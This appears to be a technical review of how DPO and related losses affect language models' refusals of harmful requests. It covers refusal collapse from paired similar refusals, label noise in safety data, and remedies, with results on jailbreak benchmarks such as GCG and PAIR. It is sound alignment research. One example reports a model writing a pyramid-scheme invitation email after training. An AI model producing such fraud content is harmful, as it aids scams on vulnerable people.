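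Length matters a great deal for refusals because the raw CHES score sums hidden states over tokens. Suppose the average hidden state is (2, 1) in a refusal, (2.2, 0.9) in a second refusal and (0.5, 2) in a compliant answer. If the refusals have 20 tokens each and the answer has 200, the raw score is 120 for the two refusals and 10,000 for the first refusal paired with the answer. A developer who discarded high scores would discard the refusal-answer pair first, even though it is the decisive one. Razin and colleagues therefore used averages instead of sums when they filtered refusal data. The scores become 0.3 for the two refusals and −2 for the refusal-answer pair, so the developer would discard the two refusals first, as intended. But the theorem leads to the raw score, which the chat tests also used, so the averaged score that worked on refusals has less theoretical support.

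### Teaching refusal and getting compliance

The refusal experiment used the SORRY-Bench pairs described earlier, over 70% of which contained two refusals. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were each trained on their own responses. Razin and colleagues discarded 15 of the 450 prompts and used about 370 for training and 65 for testing.

In one preference pair where both responses are refusals, the request is for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama's two responses each consist of a one-sentence refusal followed by an identically worded offer to help with something else. Llama wrote the requested email after DPO training.

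On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on the test prompts. Training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 48 nats in Llama and 59 in Gemma.

A further result complicates the explanation. Breaking ties between two refusals at random led to similar results, so the reward model's choice between them had little to do with the outcome. Research on label noise would describe random ties as a 50% flip rate, where the pushes in the two directions cancel on average and the model should learn nothing about which refusal is better. But the total probability of refusals can still change, as it did here. A robust loss doesn't address that change, because it protects a model from learning the wrong order.

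Second, Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. The drop after training on refusals fits the "No" and "Never" example. The drop after training on non-refusals fits less well, because if similar pairs simply sent probability to the opposite meaning, refusals should have increased. Their theory can't resolve this, because its formula for which whole responses gain probability depends on coefficients whose signs are hard to predict. They leave the question to future work.

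*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that updates from one pair also change the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as a cause of displacement. Stock refusals would be especially prone to this, since a sentence like "I can't help with that" may be the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another. Razin and colleagues prove for single tokens that such contradictions lower the probability of the chosen response.

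The size of the collapse probably depends partly on the training settings. The learning rate for each model was the largest at which the loss still fell, 5 × 10⁻⁶ in both cases. Li and colleagues used a fifth of that for their 1.9-billion-parameter model. Training was also short, since one pass over 370 pairs in batches of 32 is only 12 updates. OLMo's shift towards "Yes" was visible after 5 steps and gone after 25, so it would be useful to test whether refusals recover in a longer run.

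### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried adding a supervised term to the loss (cross entropy on the chosen response) and replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones. They also tried keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or a larger share of up to 15%. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over three runs.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
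|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 nats | −48.1 nats | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, and by more than with the supervised term |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. Above 15%, refusal rates dropped again. Fewer than 30% of the pairs could have been decisive, so a likely reason is that a looser filter lets in pairs of similar responses.

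The last row is the most informative. The filtered runs raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 28 to 46 nats in the filtered runs and rose with the supervised term. A fall in the chosen response's probability is evidently a poor guide to safety. The filtered runs look like the decisive pair in the toy model, where half the probability of "No" moved to "Never".

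The comparison with the supervised term was fair, and even favoured that term, since the researchers used whichever of three strengths gave the highest refusal rate. The comparison with DPO on all pairs is harder to judge. Five per cent of 370 is about 18 pairs, less than one batch, so under the published settings a single pass makes one update instead of 12. Fewer updates would do less damage whichever pairs were kept, but they wouldn't alone make refusals more common, so the filter must have helped. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would have shown how much.

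The human-labelled pairs differed from the original pairs in two ways. Various models wrote the responses and people labelled them, and every pair matched a refusal with a non-refusal. The second difference made every pair decisive, which may matter more than where the text came from. The learning rate was also a fifth of the one used on the original pairs, but a lower rate alone would hardly turn a loss of 59 nats into a gain of 55.

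### A weight of zero, set by similarity

Filtering is a kind of weighting. If s is 1 for the pairs a developer keeps and 0 for the others, each pair's weight is

s × (1 − p).

ROPO also gives some pairs a weight of zero, but it selects them based on their loss, which depends on the margin. The CHES filter selects pairs before training starts, based on how similar their two responses are. At the first update every pair has u = 0, so a weight that depends only on u is the same for a pair of refusals as for a decisive pair. In a run of 12 updates, the weights have little time to diverge.

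Training for longer would not help DPO much either. The probabilities of similar responses tend to move together, so the margin between them grows slowly and the pair's weight stays high. In the earlier example, where both responses were refusals in 70% of the batch's pairs, the decisive pairs' share of the weight had shrunk to 5%, and a perfect similarity filter would raise it to 100%.

The experiment with IPO supports the same conclusion. Despite its different weight curve, IPO also made refusals rarer on the same data, and the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 66 to 73 nats. Filtering the pairs helped again and prevented the collapse. IPO is only one alternative curve, though, and nobody appears to have run ROPO's loss or HyPO on these pairs.

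A developer may not need hidden states to find the harmful pairs. The judge model had already labelled every response in this experiment, so dropping every pair whose two labels matched would have been simple. Razin and colleagues show that such pairs tend to have high CHES scores, but they do not compare the two filters. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) selects pairs by safety score alone, keeping a pair only if the two responses' scores differ by more than a threshold and the chosen response is safe enough in absolute terms. The second condition removes pairs whose chosen response is itself harmful, which similarity can't detect.

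In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) describe each preference pair by the difference between the average hidden states of its two responses, then select pairs whose differences are large and don't repeat one another. The length-normalised CHES score is minus the inner product of this difference with the chosen response's average hidden state. They kept 11.6% of 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets, and DPO on those pairs recovered most of the safety gain from training on the full set. They did not include CHES in their comparison.

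### How far the result extends

Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always does this. Their models were small and already moderately safe, which produced so many pairs of refusals. Their theory assumes that training can set each hidden state freely, and it describes only the next instant of training.

Later studies have mixed results. DPO on all 259,000 of Zhang and colleagues' pairs made their models safer, so training on a large and varied dataset doesn't necessarily lead to a collapse. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measured how often models refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. The rate rose in Llama, from 92.8% to 96.2%, but fell in three other models, from 92.3% to 88.1% in ALLaM, from 92.8% to 86.1% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen and from 92.4% to 89.5% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. These drops are far smaller than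 41 points. The two Qwen models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so they may just have become more likely to answer requests in general.

The Portuguese model failed differently. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that the model refused none of 16 held-out requests after one training attempt, but it had also complied before training, so there were few refusals for training to remove.

Two of the remedies look less secure in later work. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, using DPO with per-token log-probabilities and a supervised term. The supervised term seems to have worked as intended, since the probability of the chosen responses stayed almost level and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected responses becoming less probable. But accuracy fell by 30 points on a task that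 had no examples in the preference data and required the model to answer with one of five fixed labels. Two other tasks lost 0.6 and 3.5 points. Keeping the chosen responses probable therefore does not guarantee that the model will keep its behaviour on tasks outside the preference data. Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised term and did not test refusals.

*More is Less* (2025) found that models trained on their own responses resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on responses from people or other models. When one response in a pair came from the model and the other from outside, the loss fell fast but safety was poor, probably because a model can distinguish the two by style without learning anything about harm. Li and colleagues also had trouble with human-written refusals. Razin and colleagues measured only refusal rates on SORRY-Bench, which would not reveal over-refusal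 or weakness to jailbreaks. Decisive pairs in which the model wrote both responses would avoid the difference in style, but a model that nearly always refuses produces few of them.

### Learning from similar pairs instead of dropping them

A filter that keeps 5% of the data also throws away whatever the rest could teach. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, proposed a way to use the similar pairs without taking the gradient of a preference loss on them. Their extended version, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), first sets aside every pair whose two log-probabilities under the reference model are within 3 nats of each other, and trains with DPO on the others. For the pairs set aside, it then repeats these steps:

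1. Add a small random change to the output layer, and do this 1,600 to 1,800 times from the same starting point.
2. Check each change. It passes if the chosen responses become more probable and the rejected ones less probable.
3. Combine the changes into one direction, counting those that passed in favour and the rest against.
4. Move the output layer in that direction, provided that more than 20% of the changes passed.

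Such a test detects coupling that a margin can miss, because it counts a change that lowers both probabilities as a failure. Restricting the changes to the output layer may also help, since the hidden states stay fixed.

On AlpacaEval 2, the full procedure raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 32.6% with ordinary DPO to 35.8%, and the other three models gained 1.3 to 2.0 points. On Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B-Instruct dropped from 14.4% to 10.5%. Leaving out the similar pairs without the extra steps changed little. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.9%, and both Mistral models did slightly worse.

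That last result is compatible with the CHES filter because the two methods select different pairs. Two refusals of different lengths can easily differ by more than 3 nats in log-probability, and a short refusal can be as probable as a long compliant answer. Chen and colleagues call the log-probability gap an imperfect proxy for ambiguity.

The ComPO paper also tracked the log-probabilities of individual pairs. In Llama, the chosen response's log-probability never fell and the rejected one's never rose, but the changes were tiny, at most 0.03 nats up and 0.12 nats down. Razin and colleagues had seen the log-probability of chosen refusals fall by 48 nats in the same model. ComPO's tests covered only chat, so its effect on a dataset full of paired refusals is unknown.

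## Whether to drop or press the safety pairs a model gets wrong

Filtering out pairs of similar refusals leaves the decisive pairs, and a model will still get some of those wrong. Such a pair should get less weight if its label is mistaken, but more if the model hasn't yet learned the refusal. People disagree about which to assume, partly because they use the word "wrong" in two different ways.

### Two ways to get a pair wrong

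The relative margin u is negative if the model has moved towards the compliant answer since training began, and the policy margin m is negative if the model gives that answer the higher probability. Robust losses such as ROPO depend on u, while HyPO and the ranking results of Chen and colleagues concern m.

The table shows an example of each combination at β = 0.1 and the weight each of three losses gives it. ROPO's weights are rescaled so that an undecided pair gets 0.5, as it does under DPO.

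| | Refusal has gained (u above 0) | Refusal has lost ground (u below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is ahead (m above 0) | Lead grows from 20 to 50 nats: DPO 0.05, ROPO 0.09, HyPO 0.05 | Lead shrinks from 40 to 10 nats: DPO 0.95, ROPO 0.20, HyPO 0.95 |
| Compliant answer is ahead (m below 0) | Deficit shrinks from 20 to 5 nats: DPO 0.18, ROPO 0.28, HyPO 0.62 | Deficit grows from 20 to 50 nats: DPO 0.95, ROPO 0.20, HyPO 0.99 |

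When the refusal has gained on the rejected response but is still less likely, the pair needs more weight. Possible label noise is no reason to withhold it, because the comparison probability is 0.82 and the label therefore looks correct. ROPO gives this pair more weight than DPO does, but still little, because the pair counts as satisfied. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes losses whose target margin cannot be negative, which would keep the weight up here much as HyPO does.

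A developer could also put HyPO's clipped margin into ROPO's loss, which would raise this pair's weight from 0.28 to 0.49. But a refusal that began 50 nats behind would then start training with a weight of 0.14. The combined loss would use the reference model's ranking of the two responses as evidence of a wrong label, even when the reference model wrongly answers the request and training should change that ranking.

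ROPO and HyPO also differ when the model still prefers the refusal but by a shrinking margin. HyPO only inherits its weight there from DPO, and the argument for continued pressure does not depend on this case. A low weight does little harm unless the margin keeps shrinking.

The disagreement is mainly over pairs with both margins negative, where a pair with a flipped label looks the same as one whose correct refusal conflicts with a lot of helpfulness data.

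Some clean safety pairs end up with a negative policy margin. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tested three models on held-out pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. After ordinary DPO, the unsafe response was still more probable in 11% of pairs for Llama, 14% for Qwen and 16% for Yi. The test didn't compare these margins with the reference model's, so it doesn't show how many had also fallen below them.

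### How often safety labels are wrong

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that 20% of labels were flipped. The judge model's audit in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* makes it possible to estimate the rate in two real datasets, because its totals determine how often each combination of safe and unsafe responses occurred:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic's dialogues |
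|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |

Among pairs with exactly one safe response, about 2% have reversed labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 19% do in Anthropic's dialogues. If p is a good estimate from the other pairs, a label with p = 0.05 is wrong about 28% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF and 81% of the time in Anthropic's dialogues. The same low p would therefore be a reason to keep a pair from PKU-SafeRLHF but to distrust one from Anthropic's dialogues.

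These estimates are rough, especially the 0.3%, which is a small difference between larger numbers. The judge also misses some harm. In a check of 200 model responses, its labels matched people's on 93%, and 13 of the 14 mismatches were unsafe responses that it had labeled safe.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) offers some independent support for the difference. As its researchers flipped more labels, the predictions of reward models trained on Anthropic's data became uncertain sooner than those of models trained on most other datasets. The researchers suspected that Anthropic's original labels were noisier, but they also found more pairs of similar responses in its data, which could have the same effect.

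Many of the reversed labels are systematic. In one of Anthropic's pairs, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a refusal. The annotator was judging helpfulness, and an annotator who does that consistently will also reverse the labels on similar requests. Theorems about random flips do not cover this pattern.

Disagreement between annotators also indicates label quality, though it isn't an error rate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of examples. The paper predicts more disagreement among human annotators.

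*Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers, focusing on borderline prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong. The label changed between harmful and harmless for 27.5% of these prompts. Since most of the original labels held, even a strong model's disagreement was weak evidence of a labelling error. The new labels are also uncertain, because annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels were for single prompts, so the 27.5% figure may not carry over to preference pairs.

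Disagreements also cluster by subject. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter policy and concluded that the changes "were not random noise". Most involved neutral-sounding facts that could still help someone do harm, and fraud-like cases were particularly ambiguous. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed because they had different ideas of good care. A judge model can read the two responses in a decisive pair and spot that they are labelled the wrong way round. But when people dispute whether the request is harmful, neither a judge nor a loss function can recover the correct label, because it depends on a policy that the developer has to choose first.

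### A compromise based on the relative margin

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), called wDPO in an earlier version, is meant to reduce the influence of bad labels in safety data without losing the hard examples. It uses u to judge each pair and makes two corrections.

The first correction begins only after a warm-up, to give u time to become informative. For a limited number of pairs that pull against the direction training has taken so far, CompassDPO mixes in another loss to weaken the conflicting part of the update. The second correction applies winsorizing, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with less extreme ones, to the pairs with the highest losses. A hard cap on the loss would remove these pairs from training, because a constant has zero gradient, so CompassDPO uses a soft cap that lets them keep some influence.

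Liu and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF and report that CompassDPO did better than DPO and several of its variants, especially when they had deliberately flipped labels. They report a win rate of 90.2% on the dataset's test pairs.

That is useful evidence about noisy safety data, but it may not show much about noisy refusals. If the training pairs resembled the ones in the audit, most flips only swapped two unsafe responses. A model that withstands such flips has learned which response is less harmful, which it could do without refusing. A loss in an uncommon category would also barely change a win rate over all prompts.

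Relying on u is a particular problem for rare harms. During the warm-up, the model sees many pairs that establish a direction for common kinds of request, but few for rare kinds. A correct pair about a rare harm can therefore reach the same u as a flipped pair about a common one, and u alone cannot distinguish them.

Several of the same researchers also tried a method that doesn't judge individual pairs. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) look for parameter values at which small changes barely raise the loss. At regular intervals, training shifts a small set of safety-related parameters in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. The method restricts the shift to 1% of neurons, because changing fewer than 0.5% of them accounted for over 80%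 of the worst-case increase in loss.

The shift also affects the weights. If it lowered every pair's u by 1, DPO's weight at u = 3 would rise from 0.05 to 0.12, while the weight at u = −3 would rise only from 0.95 to 0.98. The method could therefore keep some weight on satisfied pairs without adding much to the weight of misranked ones. Yang, Tao and colleagues report better safety under flipped labels, and further gains when they combined the method with losses designed for noise.

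### Rare kinds of harm

Average scores can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sorted its training and test prompts into categories and measured how often the models gave a harmful response in each. The results below combine three starting models, all of which had had their refusals removed. The last column shows the paper's proposed curriculum.

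| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses after DPO | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
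| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After DPO, the rate was 29.7% across categories with less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% across the rest. Rarity can't be the only cause, since the rarest category has the lowest rate. People may also reasonably disagree about what a model should refuse in political campaigning and professional advice. Fraud is rare in this data and, according to *CourtGuard*, ambiguous to label. A low weight on a fraud pair could therefore be a sensible response to a doubtful label, or it could be the reason the model never learns to refuse.

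The curriculum keeps the hard pairs but trains on them last. Before training, it scores difficulty by comparing the model's own answer to each prompt with the two responses in the pair. A pair is hard if the model's answer resembles the unsafe response. Training then runs in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference, which resets every pair to u = 0 and a weight of one half. Without this reset, a hard pair that had gained 15 nats from training on easier pairs would begin its stage with a weight of 0.18.

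Within each stage, the pool of available pairs grows with the square root of elapsed time. A pair at position d in the order of difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, becomes available after a fraction d² of the steps. If each batch comes evenly from the available pool, the pair's expected number of draws, compared with the average, is

∫ from d² to 1 of (1/√s) ds = 2(1 − d).

A pair at d = 0.9 therefore gets a fifth of the average number of draws. The schedule gives the hardest examples little training, even though it is presented as a way to learn from hard ones.

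Across three safety benchmarks, the average rate of harmful responses was 23.5% with ordinary DPO and about 19% when the pairs were simply ordered from easy to hard. The rate fell to about 14% with a single growing pool, which gives the hardest third of pairs only a ninth of the draws. It fell to 9.9% with the three-stage version, which restores that third to an equal share and also updates the reference model. Training less on hard pairs evidently did not prevent an improvement, but the best method trained on them more than the single pool did. Because the reference model changed too, we can't tell from this experiment how much the extra draws contributed.

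It also gives no evidence that the curriculum helps rare harms in particular. Their rate fell by 22 percentage points and the rate for common categories fell by 12, but in relative terms both fell by about three quarters. The team had already filtered the data with a judge, so these hard pairs were much less likely to be mislabelled than hard pairs in the raw datasets.

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that using a single safety objective for every pair produces a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Cat-DPO instead gives each category its own safety margin, which tightens while the model still writes unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once the model has caught up.

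If the margin is subtracted from u, a margin of 3 would raise the weight of a fraud pair at u = 3 from 0.05 to 0.50. Cat-DPO's important difference from HyPO is that its signal comes from what the model writes, whereas u and m describe only two fixed responses. This matters because one of the DPO runs in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reached near-perfect training metrics, but the model's free responses did not change even on the training prompts.

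Yang, Nian and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two base models against six other methods. They report that it improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories. This supports putting more pressure on a model where it is failing, provided the labels are correct. If a category remains unsafe because many of its labels are reversed, a tighter margin would push the model harder towards the wrong responses, and the continued failure would keep the margin tight. A developer would need to check the labels in a lagging category before letting its margin tighten.

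### What happens to correct pairs that lose weight

A developer deciding whether to drop or press these pairs needs to know which ones a robust loss suppresses. Some researchers have checked whether the suppressed pairs had flipped labels. The ROPO paper counts flips among the pairs with the highest loss, but it uses Reddit summaries, not safety data. Qu and colleagues use a small network that learns a multiplier for each pair, and they compared its average output on flipped and unflipped labels.

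With 20% of labels flipped in each dataset, the average multiplier on Reddit summaries was 0.33 for flipped pairs and 0.72 for the others. The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where the averages were 0.39 and 0.54. Flipped pairs accounted for about 10% of the total multiplier on the summaries and 15% on the dialogues. The network may have done worse on the dialogues partly because some "unflipped" labels were already wrong.

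An average of 0.54 could also mean either that most of the unflipped pairs were near that value, or that most were higher while pairs from a few unusual kinds of request were close to zero. No published study appears to have checked whether the pairs that a robust loss suppresses are mislabelled or concern rare kinds of harm.

A pair can also be hard because its two responses are nearly equal in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that these pairs, which researchers commonly discard, are useful with suitable training. Its evidence comes from chat, and the danger of training on similar responses when teaching refusals is a separate question. An experiment on whether to drop or press the safety pairs a model gets wrong should therefore exclude pairs of nearly equal quality.

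The necessary labels already exist. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) annotated 265,000 question-answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. A test that could settle the dispute would go as follows:

1. Select decisive pairs and have people confirm that the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies.
2. Cut a few categories to about 1% of the data each. Repeat the experiment with different categories cut, so that a difficult subject is not mistaken for a rare one.
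3. Flip 2% of the labels in one set of runs and 20% in another, in rare and common categories alike. Add a run in which the flips are concentrated in one category, as real disagreements often are.
4. Train the same starting model with DPO, ROPO, HyPO, CompassDPO and Cat-DPO, and match the size of their first updates.
5. Record u, m and the weight of every pair throughout training.
6. Measure refusals of new harmful requests in each category, and of harmless requests on the same subjects. About 300 requests per category would usually be enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 70% from one of 80%.

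The key comparison is between correct pairs from rare categories and flipped pairs from common ones. If ROPO gives low weights to the flipped pairs but not to the rare ones, and refusals in the rare categories keep up with DPO's, then lowering the weight of misranked pairs is safe. If both groups get the same low weights and refusals in the rare categories fall behind, ROPO is resisting noise but also suppressing what the model could learn about harms it has seldom seen. The risk with HyPO is the opposite. It may raise refusals at a 2% flip rate but strengthen the wrong labels at 20%. Whether to drop or press misranked pairs could well depend on the flip rate, in which case a developer would have to estimate the error rate of the refusal labels before choosing a loss.

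## Whether changed losses improve safety in tests

Changing a pair's weight can't change the balance between the push on the refusal and the push on the harmful answer, so researchers worried about displacement have proposed losses that can. Some keep the chosen response's probability near or above its starting value. Others rebalance the two pushes or use safety labels. If displacement is the main reason DPO fails to teach refusal, models trained with these losses should comply with fewer harmful requests than models trained with DPO on the same pairs.

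### Five ways to protect the chosen response

Write a for the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began, and h for the change in the rejected one's, so that u = β(a − h). Five published losses are then:

- DPO with a supervised term: −log σ(β(a − h)) − λ log π(y⁺ | x)
- DPO-Positive: −log σ(β[a − h − λ max(0, −a)])
- Cal-DPO: −log σ(a − h) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (h + 1/(2β))²
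- Bounded DPO: −log σ(β[a − log(λeʰ + 1 − λ)])
- SquaredPO: −log σ(β[a e⁻ᵃ − h e⁻ʰ])

The developer sets λ, which has a different role in each loss.

The supervised term adds a constant push on the chosen response, so the ratio of the chosen coefficient to the rejected one is 1 + λ/[β(1 − p)]. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this ratio starts at 1.2 and reaches 3.3 once the margin has grown by 31 nats. These values are the lower and upper edges of the disentanglement band in the earlier example. Above the upper edge, the loss raises the probability of both responses. The term doesn't guarantee a minimum probability for the chosen response, because strong coupling can still outweigh it.

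DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, differs from DPO only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model. The loss then weights the chosen response's log-probability 1 + λ times as heavily as the rejected response's. For the loss to be below its starting value, the rejected response must have lost at least 1 + λ nats for every nat the chosen response has lost. With λ = 5, a refusal can lose 10 nats only if the harmful answer has lost at least 60. The refusal can still become very improbable if the harmful answer's probability falls far enough.

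Cal-DPO sets a separate target for each response. With β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability should rise by 5 nats and the rejected one's should fall by 5. These targets determine both probabilities, which the margin alone cannot do. But if the harmful answer started 20 nats ahead of the refusal, it is still 10 ahead when both targets are met, and the loss then penalizes further change, as IPO does.

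Bounded DPO (2025) replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference values. With λ = 0.5, a fall in the rejected response's log-probability counts for at most 0.69 nats, however large the fall. So if the loss on a pair is below its starting value, the chosen response can't have lost more than 0.69 nats. This is the firmest limit of the five on how far the chosen response can fall, but the mixture also weakens the push against the harmful answer as that answer becomes less likely. After the harmful answer has lost 3 nats, the push against it is only 5% as strong as the push towards the refusal.

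The theory behind SquaredPO comes from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026). DPO is derived with a penalty for moving away from the reference model on any response. The paper proves that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. With this narrower penalty, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal model gives both responses in a pair at most 1/e (about 37%) of their reference probability.

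The factor 1/e comes from t log t, the function DPO uses to measure divergence, which has its minimum at t = 1/e. SquaredPO instead uses ½(log t)², which has its minimum at t = 1. Probabilities are then no longer forced to fall, but they still can, because the theorem guarantees only that each response ends at or below its reference probability. For this reason, Pipano and colleagues call their condition necessary for preventing displacement.

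The formula also suggests a problem for refusal training. The term a e⁻ᵃ is largest at a = 1, so the loss stops raising a refusal's probability once it has gained 1 nat, and lowers it after that. With β = 0.1, when a harmful answer has lost only 3 nats, u is already about 6 and the pair weight is 0.002. If β is a hundred times smaller, this happens at about 7 nats. Whole responses often differ by tens of nats, so many refusals would remain less probable than the answers they are meant to replace.

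The table below compares the losses when the log-probability of a refusal has fallen by 2 nats and that of a compliant answer by 10, with β = 0.1. The values were calculated for this report, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | Push raising the refusal | Push lowering the compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Supervised term, λ = 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.33 | 0.055 |
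| Cal-DPO | 14 | −10 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.053 | almost 0 |
| SquaredPO | 0 | 0 |

Cal-DPO would raise the probability of the harmful answer again, because it has fallen below its target. SquaredPO would leave both answers' probabilities unchanged, even though the refusal is less probable than when training began.

Most of the evidence for these losses comes from tasks other than refusal. The original tests of DPO-Positive covered mathematics, reasoning and chat, and those of Cal-DPO covered dialogues and summaries. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes on summaries of Reddit posts. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive scores on summaries and chat. The exception is the supervised term, which Razin and colleagues tested on refusals. It prevented the collapse, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more.

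### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, rebalance each pair according to how well the model "comprehends" the two responses. Their measure is mutual information, I. They estimate it as the average uncertainty of the model's next token without the prompt, minus the average uncertainty with it. The loss replaces β(a − h) with β(λ⁺a − λ⁻h), where

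λ⁺ = 2(I⁻)^α / [(I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α] and λ⁻ = 2(I⁺)^α / [(I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α].

A further factor restores DPO's weight for each pair, so the method changes only the balance between the two responses. The response with higher mutual information gets the smaller weight. With the paper's α of 1.5, a refusal with twice the mutual information of the harmful answer is weighted by 0.52 and the answer by 1.48.

On harmful prompts, the safe response tended to have the higher mutual information. Balanced DPO therefore often weakens the push towards the refusal and strengthens the push against the harmful answer, which is the opposite of the change that the displacement argument supports. With the two gradients from the earlier example, the refusal's log-probability would fall at a rate of 1.25 instead of 0.20.

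The trained models nevertheless became safer. The researchers used 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and for the harmful prompts they chose pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The safety columns give the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe response. StrongREJECT contains plain harmful requests, GCG adds text found by automated search, and PAIR uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

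| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | GCG | PAIR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | None | 80.5 | 97.4 | 58 | 71.2 |
| | DPO | 84.0 | 93.5 | 76 | 72.3 |
| | SafeDPO | 86.5 | 90.9 | 68 | 71.5 |
| | Balanced DPO | 92.0 | 98.6 | 80 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 47.1 | 77.0 | 32 | 39.0 |
| | DPO | 70.3 | 65.3 | 72 | 39.8 |
| | SafeDPO | 72.2 | 46.7 | 78 | 38.4 |
| | Balanced DPO | 73.5 | 81.8 | 80 | 38.7 |
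| Vicuna-7B | None | 67.5 | 75.4 | 44 | 16.1 |
| | DPO | 78.9 | 90.5 | 56 | 16.6 |
| | SafeDPO | 80.5 | 79.2 | 52 | 16.2 |
| | Balanced DPO | 85.6 | 90.9 | 58 | 16.5 |

Balanced DPO beat DPO on every safety test for all three models, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The size of the gain is less certain. PAIR used 50 requests, and Balanced DPO led by only one to four of them. The team also chose α by comparing StrongREJECT scores on Qwen, and the 8-point headline gain comes from that same test and model. The same α gave gains of 3 and 7 points on the other two models.

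One ablation kept the correcting factor but left out the balanced weights. If both weights are 1, the factor is also exactly 1, so the run should reproduce DPO, but it scored 86.6% on StrongREJECT against DPO's 84.0%. Either the code still used the weights inside the factor, or repeated runs differ by a couple of percentage points.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, so their results don't measure how often models refuse harmless ones. Training a model more strongly against harmful answers could easily make those refusals more common.

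### SafeDPO and the order of the pairs

Besides adding the margin described earlier, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, change the data, using a label for whether each response is safe. The method applies three rules to pairs that annotators ranked by helpfulness:

1. If the chosen response is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
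3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

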